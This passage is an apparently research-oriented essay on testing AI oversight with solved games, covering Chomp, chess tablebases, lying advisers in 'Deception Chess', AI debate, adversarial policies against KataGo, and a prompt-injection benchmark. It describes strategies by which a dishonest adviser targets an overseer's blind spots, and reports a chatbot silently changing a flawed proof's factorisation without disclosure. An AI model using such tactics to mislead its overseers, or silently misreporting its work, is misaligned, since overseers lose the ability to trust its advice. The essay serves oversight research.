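The recorded games show why the extra column matters. On a square board, the program first took the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This left only the top row and the left column, two arms of equal length. Whenever the opponent shortened one arm, the program shortened the other by the same amount, until the opponent had only the poisoned square left. A player who knows this trick can win on a square board of any size.

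On a 9 by 10 board, the same first move leaves one arm of eight squares and one of nine. The opponent can take one square from the longer arm and then copy the player's moves, so this first move now loses. The solver's winning first moves are to remove either a 3 by 3 block from the bottom right corner or the last six squares of the bottom row. Both leave a large, irregular shape, and the player has no simple copying rule to follow from there.

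The number of positions does not explain the failure. The rows of a Chomp position never get longer from top to bottom, so a board with m rows and n columns has (m + n)! / (m! × n!) positions, including the empty board. That gives 92,378 positions for the 9 by 10 board, where the program failed, and 184,756 for the 10 by 10 board, where it played correctly in its recorded game.

The program could still use the copying trick when the right shape appeared. In a recorded game on the 10 by 11 board, both players made mistakes early on, but once the position had shrunk to two arms, the winning player copied the opponent's moves correctly.

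Kong and colleagues tested whether better training would help by adding a penalty when the network gave too little probability to the solver's best moves, while leaving the search unchanged. The program then played all 60 games on the 10 by 11 board perfectly, although that board has almost four times as many positions as the 9 by 10. The network was evidently large enough to learn good play there, but self-play alone had not taught it. Self-play may have failed partly because a player can make a mistake and still win when the opponent also errs, which teaches the network that the bad position was good. In Connect Four, the losing player went on to win from 14.4 percent of the positions that the solver marked as lost. Adding the solver's moves did not reduce this figure, so such wins cannot be the whole explanation.

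This remedy needs an answer key, and it left some errors even in Chomp. The program that played every full game perfectly on the 10 by 11 board missed the winning move in 6 of 35 random positions. Perfect play from the start rarely leads to such positions, so the program may have had little training on them.

Methods can also fail to transfer between small games. Earlier work had suggested that a network would learn Nim better if it saw several recent positions at once. The same change did not help in Chomp, where the network matched the solver 48.3 percent of the time on the 9 by 10 board and 46.3 percent on the 10 by 11. Kong and colleagues suggest this may be because a move in Nim changes one heap in a simple way, whereas a move in Chomp can remove a large block and alter many future options. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026)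 reports a related contrast between game-playing networks whose weights an AI model wrote directly. The network for Nim needed no table of positions, while the one for a reduced version of Othello needed 2,474 stored exceptions.

The Chomp comparison has limits. Each set of 60 games came from only three training runs, and the evidence of perfect play on square boards is one recorded game per board. On the rectangular boards, the programs practiced for only about 7,000 games, and longer training or more search might have helped. The Connect Four score is also strict, because a winning move counts as a mismatch if a faster win was available. Kong and colleagues caution against assuming that their results apply beyond these two games. Still, the contrast between square and rectangular boards is hard to attribute to size, because the copying trick explains it so directly.

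### Whether research is larger than chess

Counting positions makes sense in a game because the rules define what a position is. Marking each square of a 10 by 11 Chomp board as present or absent gives 2¹¹⁰ combinations, or about 10³³, but the rules allow only 352,716 of them. The game is equally hard under either description, but the smaller number is the correct count of positions.

Research has no rules that fix how many states it has. One person might describe a planned survey with ten yes-or-no choices, which gives 1,024 possible surveys. Another might use thirty, which gives about a billion, but this doesn't make the survey a million times harder to design. Whether research has more states than chess therefore depends on how we describe research. This doesn't help defenders of solved games much, because they can't show that research falls within the range of sizes the tables cover either.

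Structure is easier to compare than size. A reviewer can ask whether the parts of a task can be judged separately. They can in the Go puzzles, where the solver can handle solutions of more than 60 moves because the disputed areas do not affect one another. A long program made of independent parts might be easier to review than a short policy memo in which every recommendation changes the effects of the others. The reviewer can also ask whether a shortcut that worked on earlier cases depends on a feature that the new case lacks.

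On the present evidence, a change in structure is a bigger problem than size itself. Size still matters because larger tasks can contain structure that smaller ones lack, and because nobody can solve them to check whether the old shortcuts still work. The failure in Chomp would have been easy to miss on an unsolved board, since every game the program played against itself would still have produced a winner.

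An experiment could test this by having overseers practise judging advice on square Chomp boards, then moving them either to a larger square board or to a rectangular one of similar size. If their error rate rose only on the rectangular board, the cause would be the board's structure, not its size. We don't yet know whether people or AI systems that judge someone else's advice would fail in the same way as the programs in these studies, which chose their own moves.

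## Does it matter that games have an opponent?

An overseer who takes advice on chess may face both an opponent across the board and a dishonest adviser who wants the overseer to accept bad moves. Minimax values account for the opponent, because they give the result against perfect replies, but not for the adviser, because a move has the same value whoever recommends it.

Outside games, a task can have an opponent without an adversarial AI system, or the reverse. In research, nature is not an opponent. A chemist who planned as if it were would have to expect the most misleading possible contamination in every sample, and she would never run an experiment. Worst-case values are therefore too pessimistic for most research plans. But the AI system that proposes the experiment could still mislead her into approving a bad one.

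Code does have opponents when people attack it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The benchmark rewrites its attacks to get past whatever defence is in place, because a real attacker moves last and adapts. The two strongest defences restricted where the agent could get the inputs for its tools, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Planning for the worst case makes sense here, as it does in chess, although nobody has a complete list of the attacker's moves.

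Policy usually involves several parties whose aims partly agree. Suppose a flood wall protects two towns only if each builds its half. Each half costs 3 million dollars and the finished wall saves each town 5 million, so both gain 2 million by building. A town that treated its neighbour as a chess opponent would expect it not to build, so it would build nothing itself and both towns would flood.

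### Equal values, unequal difficulty

Even in a game, assuming a perfect opponent hides how hard a position is for fallible players. Miller and colleagues, who proposed the experiment with chess advisers of unknown loyalty, use an argument by their co-author, the mathematician Olle Häggström. Two positions can both be draws under perfect play, even though a grandmaster will never go wrong in one and the other demands a series of moves that are hard to find. That difference depends on how humans see the board, and top players steer their opponents towards the harder positions.

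As an invented example, suppose the defender must find the only saving move ten times in a row and has a 95 percent chance each time. The chance of holding the draw is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In the easy position it is close to 100 percent.

Matches in which an engine starts without some of its pieces show how large this effect can be. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), people who started a rook ahead needed to play almost perfectly to win. The engine gradually reduced its disadvantage until a serious human error made the game close, and then usually won as the human made smaller errors. One game at two-knight odds ended as a draw because a computer crashed. The position was theoretically drawn, but probably too difficult for the human to hold. The organiser of a prize challenge in March 2026 expected that only the world's top grandmasters could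 come out ahead of the engine over a series of games (Leela Chess Zero, *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds*, 2026). A side missing two knights presumably loses against perfect play, but few humans can beat the engine from that position.

A hostile adviser could therefore do harm without recommending an error. In a drawn position, it could always suggest the drawing move that leads to the most difficult play and wait for the player to make a mistake. A tablebase would mark each suggestion as correct. An experiment that counts only how many bad moves the overseer accepts would miss this kind of sabotage, so it should also record how the games end.

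### An adviser who chooses where to lie

A dishonest adviser also undermines the reweighting formula, because the overseer's error rate at each level of difficulty is an average over many problems. Write e(x) for the chance that the overseer misjudges advice on problem x. Then, at difficulty d,

error rate when bad advice falls at random = average of e(x) over problems of difficulty d

error rate against a liar = up to the largest e(x) among problems of difficulty d that the liar can bring about

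Suppose an overseer faces 100 equally difficult problems and would accept bad advice on 20 of them, always the same 20. If bad advice is given on problems chosen at random, she accepts it 20 percent of the time. A liar who knew which 20 problems these were and lied only on them would succeed every time. A liar with a rough idea of them, who lied on 25 problems that included 15 of the 20, would succeed 60 percent of the time. Reweighting by difficulty would still give 20 percent, because the problems are all equally difficult.

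Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ran a small experiment that shows this concentration of errors. A program had to name a handwritten digit after seeing only six of its bright pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4 percent of the time, and its errors were spread fairly evenly over the digits. Then two other programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest side won on 88.9 percent of images, even though the dishonest side could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work.

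The debate made the judge much more reliable overall, but most of the successful lies passed some other digit off as an 8 or a 9. A 5 could easily be passed off as an 8. The researchers think this happened because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would be bright. The judge's errors on random pixels would not have shown where the liar would succeed.

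The gap between the harm done by targeted and random interference may widen in larger games. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of the options available to a program that has learned poker by playing against itself. Targeted removals hurt the program 2.2 times as much as random ones in a simplified poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531 states. Removing options differs from giving bad advice, and both games are tiny, but the trend is a further reason to distrust error rates based on random mistakes.

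A lying chess adviser only partly controls which positions arise, because the player and the opponent also choose moves. It also risks exposure with each lie. Miller and colleagues expect it to look for positions in which a bad move seems good until several moves later, which requires a model of human judgement. Programs such as Maia, which predicts human moves and mistakes, are a step towards such a model. A research adviser might have more control if it could decide which experiments to propose and which results to mention.

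None of this requires an intention to deceive. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers don't notice, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, so the remaining mistakes are much like those that someone trying to deceive the reviewers would choose.

A solved game can still help, because researchers can train an adviser to fool a particular overseer and use the tablebase to count how often it succeeds. That count is a minimum for how often the overseer can be fooled, since an adviser that is better at deception might succeed more often.

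### Two games of Deception Chess

According to LessWrong's *Chess* page, Zane, a contributor to an online forum, proposed in October 2023 to test human players with lying advisers, and organised two games. *Deception Chess* is Zane's account of the first. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the American scale and faced a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Alex discussed each move in a group chat with three advisers, the best of whom was rated about 1500 to 1600. Zane advised honestly, while the other two lied.

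Alex won, but afterwards gave a 70 percent chance that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to give good advice at first and betray Alex later, but the chess program played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. When Zane recommended a queen move, Aphyer thought it was the best move available and made up a danger that the queen could get trapped. Alex believed Aphyer and played something else. The participants later checked the game with an engine and found that the danger was real, so the lie had kept Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game.

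Late in the game, Zane, who was advising honestly, recommended a pawn advance that would have led to a simple win, but Alex rejected it as suspicious because it looked like a sacrifice. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should hold back good moves that look like traps.

Alex judged the moves and paid little attention to who was lying. Alex treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal and rejected positions that looked risky, even when the advisers strongly recommended them. Alex found it much easier to judge a suggested move than to think of a good one. The method worked well while the liars were mostly telling the truth.

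Zane found the win encouraging but doubted that it would generalise. The advisers were not much stronger than the player, and the game was shorter than Zane would have liked. A hostile AI system would probably not rescue its victim by accident. The liars had also spent half the game building trust, whereas a real adviser might have many more chances to deceive and might need to succeed only once.

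In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated around 1900 on Chess.com. On the decisive move, a liar urged the player to capture a rook, while the honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder. The player, short of time, took the rook at once, lost his queen in return and was soon checkmated. He said afterwards that he had been sure this adviser was lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he named the other with 90 percent confidence.

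Alex won while trusting a liar, and the second player lost even though he could pick out both liars. Researchers who run such experiments should therefore measure how well people choose moves separately from how well they spot liars.

Zane worried that the liars had a greater advantage in the second game because the gap in skill was larger. The advisers could not explain lines of more than a move or two to a beginner, so they argued from general principles, and the honest one found it harder to show why his advice was better. But the player was also confused about chess notation and pressed for time, and two games with different people are too few to separate these causes. Some readers replied that the confusion belongs in the test, since people who take advice from far more capable AI systems will also be confused. That is a fair point, but an experimenter studying lying would still need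 a comparison game in which an equally confused player has only honest advisers.

### Playing a disagreement to the end

Readers of the proposal also disagreed about whether chess can model the problem at all. One suggested that the advisers should play complete games against each other from the current position before each move. The player would then copy whichever adviser won most often. Liars can win these games only by playing well, so the player would get good moves whether or not the winner was honest.

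Zane ruled this out because nobody can test a plan for controlling a powerful AI system in a distant galaxy before deciding what to do on Earth. The reader answered that the ban would be almost impossible to enforce. If one adviser objects that a rook move loses to a capture, and another replies that a queen move then wins, they are already playing the game in words. The organiser could allow each adviser only one recommendation and one answer to a question, or shorten the clock so that advisers don't have time to talk through long lines of play. Zane was open to both, and thought that real discussions avoid the problem because the world is too complex and uncertain for talk to serve as a trial run.

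The opponent, which Zane wanted to remove, is central to the case for AI debate. Irving and colleagues note that a novice can't judge a single Go move by a program far above human level. But the novice can ask a second copy of the program for the best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends, when anyone who can count can tell who won. They propose doing the same for questions in general. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, a human decides which said the most true and useful things, and each is trained to win. This makes oversight a zero-sum game, in which each system has a reason to expose the other's lies.

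In symbols, if H is the judge's verdict on question q after the statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the first debater can force a win when

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

This has the same structure as a forced win in chess. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play and a judge who can do only a modest amount of computing, such debates can settle any question in a very large class called PSPACE. That class includes who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

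Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question that would take too much work to answer directly. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven.

1. Bob asks for her count in each half. She gives four for 1 to 8, which is right, and three for 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half.
2. She gives two for 9 to 12 and one for 13 to 16. Bob challenges the first of these.
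3. She gives one for 9 to 10 and one for 11 to 12. Bob again challenges the first.
4. She must now claim that either 9 or 10 is prime, and the judge can check that neither is.

If Alice's count is wrong, at least one part must be wrong however she divides it, and Bob can point to that part. The judge only has to add the parts and test one number. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

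The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes that assumption for some problems. Under its rules, the side arguing for the right answer does better even when its computing time is limited.

Whether debate works on a real question depends largely on where the argument ends. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested for each setting. They note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. A debate about a research plan may likewise end in a disagreement about an experiment that would take ten years or be too dangerous to run. It may also end at a claim that the judge wrongly believes, such as that the aether exists. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*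 (2019) points out that any two-player zero-sum game can serve as a debate about who wins it, but few problems come in that form.

Researchers could turn the dispute into an experiment by varying how many moves of a disputed line the advisers may show. An overseer who sees no moves has only the recommendation to go on, while one who sees the line through to checkmate only needs to know the rules. Researchers could check her verdicts against a tablebase to measure how quickly they improve between these extremes, and whether each extra move helps or hurts advisers who lie. Research debates also fall between the extremes, because a calculation or a quick test can settle some disputes but not others.

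### How much one recommendation reveals

If advisers can't play a line out, the overseer may have to judge them by single recommendations. Another reader of the Deception Chess games roughly estimated how little a single move reveals. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a weak player to 3500 for the best engines, and a 300-point gap is enough to tell two players apart reasonably well, so chess has about ten distinguishable levels of skill.

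Now treat a game as 30 separate contests, one for each move, in which the better player always has the same small advantage. Over the whole game the advantage adds up to 30 times its size on one move. Luck grows only by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. A whole game therefore separates players about 5.5 times as sharply as a single move does, and the number of levels that one move can distinguish is

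10 / √30 ≈ 1.8

In this model, when the overseer sees only one move, the range from weak amateur to best engine shrinks to fewer than two levels. Two advisers of similar strength would be almost impossible to tell apart.

The reader contrasted this with a model in which most moves hardly matter and a few rare blunders decide the game. Most recommendations then don't help distinguish a strong adviser from a weak one, because both would suggest something adequate. On a pivotal move, though, the difference is nearly as easy to see as over a whole game. The rook capture in the second game of Deception Chess looks like such a move.

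Under the first model, an overseer who picks at random between a good and a bad adviser would play about halfway between their levels. Under the second, she would play almost as badly as the bad adviser, because accepting one blunder is enough to lose. The second model also makes things easier for a dishonest adviser, who can give sound advice until a pivotal move.

The reader proposed measuring this without any lying. A person would play with advice from one engine, and then from two engines of different strengths without knowing which was which. The reader suspected that people might side with the weaker engine because its moves are closer to their own. But the reader did not much want to run the experiment, because they doubted that any result would change anyone's mind about the larger questions of AI risk.

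That doubt is reasonable about the larger questions, since even an exact answer for chess would not show whether research depends on many small advantages or a few decisive mistakes. The experiment is still worth running as a baseline for studies of lying advisers. If overseers can't tell a strong honest adviser from a weak honest one, then some of the losses in Deception Chess would have happened without any deception.

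### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak ones

The advice in these experiments came from humans or from engines that people treat as reliable. Go shows that a program can be far stronger than any human on average and still fail badly against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to its weights. Its training used less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be superhuman, and still won 72 percent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

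The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. Human experts have learned to do this without a computer's help. KataGo beats champions, yet it loses to an attacking program that plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it.

A single rating per player can't represent a circle like this. An Elo calculation based on ordinary games would give the attacker almost no chance against KataGo. Engels and colleagues use the same type of calculation for the estimates in their oversight games. These estimates describe how an overseer does against the models in the sample, but an adversary trained against that overseer could do much better than those models.

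*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun, was to train KataGo on positions that contain rings. For the second, the researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender then learned to resist. For the third, they built a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

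| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, from an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
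| A different kind of network | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, and defending against any one known attack took little computing power. But so did creating new attacks. That same attacker needed less than 5 percent of the computing power that went into the program it beat. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people find all these variations about equally easy to handle.

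Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended work than in Go, which has fixed rules, few legal moves and programs far above human level. The comparison is closest for AI overseers, because an adviser that can query a copy of its overseer is in the same position as the attackers in these experiments, whereas a human reviewer won't take part in millions of practice games. The results also offer some good news for human oversight, since an amateur could have warned KataGo about the ring. A much weaker overseer can therefore sometimes catch a mistake that a superhuman system misses.

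A recent Go match fits the same pattern. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). He won by playing well, but he needed help. He started with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

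A month later the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing deliberately messy, foolish-looking moves. He added that this can work even when the program starts with nine extra stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). The best human needs two extra stones to beat a top program with sound play, but someone who knows the program's weakness may be able to win after giving it nine. If researchers test an overseer only on advisers who are honest or make random mistakes, they could miss a similar weakness until an adviser has a reason to look for it.

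## Does it matter that a tablebase gives no reasons?

For each position, a chess tablebase gives the result and usually how many moves away it is. It leaves out what the winning side is trying to do, which features make the win possible, and whether the same idea would work if a king stood one square further away.

The table for Counting-to-21 has the same gap. It lists a win at totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 and a loss at 11, but not the single rule that explains all its entries, which is to leave a total one more than a multiple of five. A player who knows the rule finds every position easy. At zero, nine turns from the end, she says 1 as readily as she would say 21 from 17. She would also start with 1 if the target were 2,001 and the end were 801 turns away.

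How hard a position is therefore depends on which explanations the judge has. Write E for those explanations:

difficulty of x for a judge who knows E = least work that takes the judge from E to the right verdict on x

A scale based on distance to the end does not depend on E. Neither does the share of legal moves that are errors, which is 75 percent at zero whether or not the player knows the rule. An observed error rate does depend on E, but it averages over whoever played. If half the players at zero know the rule and the other half guess, the observed rate is 37.5 percent, which is not the error rate of either group.

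Chess players know many such rules. For example, a lone king can catch a running pawn if it can step inside an imaginary square whose side is the pawn's path to the far edge of the board, so players don't have to count out both sides' moves. Another position just as far from its result may have no such shortcut. This may be one reason distance to checkmate accounted for so little of the variation in individual verdicts when Salant and Spenkuch tested online players. It also means the reweighting formula needs another condition. An error rate from chess applies to research plans of equal difficulty only if the reviewers have equally useful explanations.

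Even the rule about multiples of five is only a shorter table. It works because a player can always answer n with 5 − n, and someone who knows this can adapt when the game changes. If players may add up to 5 instead of up to 4, a player can answer n with 6 − n, so the winning totals become 3, 9, 15 and 21. Someone who knew only the old rule would open with 1, and the opponent could bring the total to 3 and go on to win. A reason helps a judge see where a result stops applying, which a list of results can't do.

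### What experts could take from the tables

Häggström (2007), in *Objective Truth versus Human Understanding in Mathematics and in Chess*, used thought experiments about computer oracles to question the view that mathematics is purely a quest for objective truth. The chess oracle gives the true result of every position. ChessBase's *Is chess more complete than life?* (2007) describes a hypothetical endgame table for all 32 pieces, which would contain the same information and define perfect play.

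Even with that table, a player would still have something to learn, since it doesn't show which positions human opponents find difficult. Miller and colleagues, who build on Häggström's essay, guess that someone who followed a perfect oracle might beat a world-class opponent 99 percent of the time, though the true figure could be 90 or 99.9. An oracle trying to help also has to be believed, so it may need to choose moves that look strong to the player as well as being strong, as Miller and colleagues point out.

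Tablebase moves often don't look strong. Miller and colleagues cite a 2002 study of endgame tables by the English grandmaster John Nunn as evidence that the best play sometimes strikes people as "outright weird". Experts can still learn something from the tables, since Nunn wrote books that turn them into advice for human players.

Some endings stay weird for a very long time. With a rook and knight against two knights, the longest forced win takes 262 moves to reach checkmate. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than someone who had learned chess the day before. A player with the table could win, but if asked why the fortieth move was better than the alternatives, she could only point to the table.

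Those 262 moves may follow a plan that nobody has found, or they may have no explanation much shorter than the analysis itself. The tablebase doesn't show which is true. The difference matters for oversight because a good teacher could raise the limit of human ability only if there is such a plan to teach.

### Teaching grandmasters by example

Experts may be able to learn from a superhuman program even when nobody can put the lesson into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

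They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, the long list of numbers it computes for each position. AlphaZero's search compares the line of play it prefers with lines it rejects. The researchers looked for a list of weights v that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

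Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activity after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising the sum pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something.

The first test, of whether a concept could be taught, eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts found this way. The researchers trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, then checked whether it chose the full program's move more often in new positions. The second test, for novelty, eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest. It kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could.

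Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on puzzles based on 13 of the concepts, with each grandmaster covering three or four. They tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for that set, and then tried a second set. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
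|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the evidence supports no more than that. No comparison group of grandmasters tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The second set may have been easier, or, as the researchers acknowledge, the grandmasters may only have learned to expect strange moves. A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, which can be wrong, unlike a tablebase's.

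One of the puzzles illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero sent the bishop further forward, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which justifies the apparent waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose.

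The researchers describe this concept as a combination of familiar ideas, but warn that their description may be incomplete. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four after. So people can apparently learn part of an idea from examples, without having it stated.

For an overseer, the result is encouraging but indirect. The grandmasters learned to find AlphaZero's moves, but nobody tested whether they had become better at rejecting bad ones. A follow-up could test this by having them judge a mix of good and bad recommendations before and after the lessons. The method also requires a trained network's internal activity, which a tablebase doesn't have. Researchers could instead train a network on a solved ending, search it for concepts, and use the tablebase to mark the puzzle answers reliably.

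### When the reasons are part of the work

A chess player can use a winning move without knowing why it wins. People who commission research or policy advice usually need the reasons too, because they will apply them to later decisions. Suppose an AI system advises a city to close a street to cars because shops on closed streets elsewhere sold more. The advice may be right for that city because the closure will prevent accidents, even if the sales figures are worthless. A second city that copied the plan to help its shops would be disappointed, and an oracle that had confirmed the first city's decision would not have prevented this.

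An overseer therefore has to ask whether the recommendation is right and whether the stated reason supports it. She may also need to know whether the system relied on that reason or produced it afterwards to satisfy her. If the system was choosing whatever reviewers tend to approve, its next recommendation could be bad even though this one was good.

A right answer can come with a bad reason even in mathematics, where answers can be checked with certainty. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression gives 1. They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The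 chatbot used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change, and the Lean version passed. Anyone who relied on that result to judge the original proof would have approved a mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in a far more important case, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, but that referees still have to check the paper's own reasoning in the usual way. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

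Researchers can use a solved game to test some reasons for a move, even though it supplies none. Suppose an adviser recommends pushing a pawn because the enemy king is too far away to stop it. Researchers can move the king closer, one square at a time, and look up each position. If the push still wins when the king stands beside the pawn's path, the reason was wrong or incomplete. Schut and colleagues did something similar when they compared the queen sacrifice with and without Black's pawn move.

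The same altered positions help show whether the adviser used the reason it gave. If it still recommends the push just as confidently when the tablebase result has changed from a win to a draw, it probably wasn't relying on the king's distance. A change in its advice would be weaker evidence that it was, since moving the king can affect the position in other ways.

There is reason to suspect that such gaps are common. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers that drive its strong play. An explanation in human terms might therefore describe what the network represents in its early layers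 and miss what decides the move.

Only half of this procedure works on open-ended tasks. An overseer can change one detail of a research plan and see whether the adviser's recommendation changes, much as researchers altered criminal records to test bail decisions. But she can't look up the true value of the altered plan, so she has to judge for herself whether the reason is sound.

### A proof that nobody had to read

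The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a strong counterexample to the idea that oversight needs reasons. The problem had been open since 1859 when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with no paper for people to read.

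The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had established:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had tried it.
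3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independently written programs checked it, and two of those come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another check, which covered all 175,187 files and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nobody had followed the argument from beginning to end, but mathematicians can rely on the result without doing so. Many published theorems that assume the hypothesis no longer need that assumption.

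A proof that people can read may be less secure. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that appeared on the same day. A specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the draft's release, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

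A later proof of the same theorems also shows that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. On 25 November, five days after Alpöge's original, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too. The group also posted a 300,000-line edition meant to be more readable, so the shortest version is apparently not the easiest to follow. Alpöge himself suspected that most of his original was unnecessary, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

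### What mathematicians still wanted

Mathematicians remained interested in the proof after it was certified. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk about it. Rubinstein had begun a guide in the style of a classical paper, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page second version, dated two days after the announcement, reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proved none of them outright. The account that a person could follow was therefore still incomplete, although the theorem was already certain.

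One benefit of an explanation is that its reader doesn't have to rely on trust. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a reader can in principle check an ordinary proof herself, so her grounds for believing it don't rest on anyone's word. Someone who accepts the Riemann proof because several programs verified it is trusting those programs and the people who ran them. That trust is well placed, and mathematicians also rely on one another's results without rechecking them, so the need for trust seems a weak reason to call the triumph empty.

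A better reason for wanting an explanation is that it may help with the next problem. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) holds that mathematicians ultimately want understanding from their subject, not only true statements. He cites the mathematician William Thurston's view that success means enabling people to think more clearly about mathematics. In an online exchange (Chow and Tao, 2025), Terence Tao argued that people who work towards a proof gain skill and draw insights from failed attempts, and that some of this carries over into the written proof. People who are given a finished proof may miss all of these benefits.

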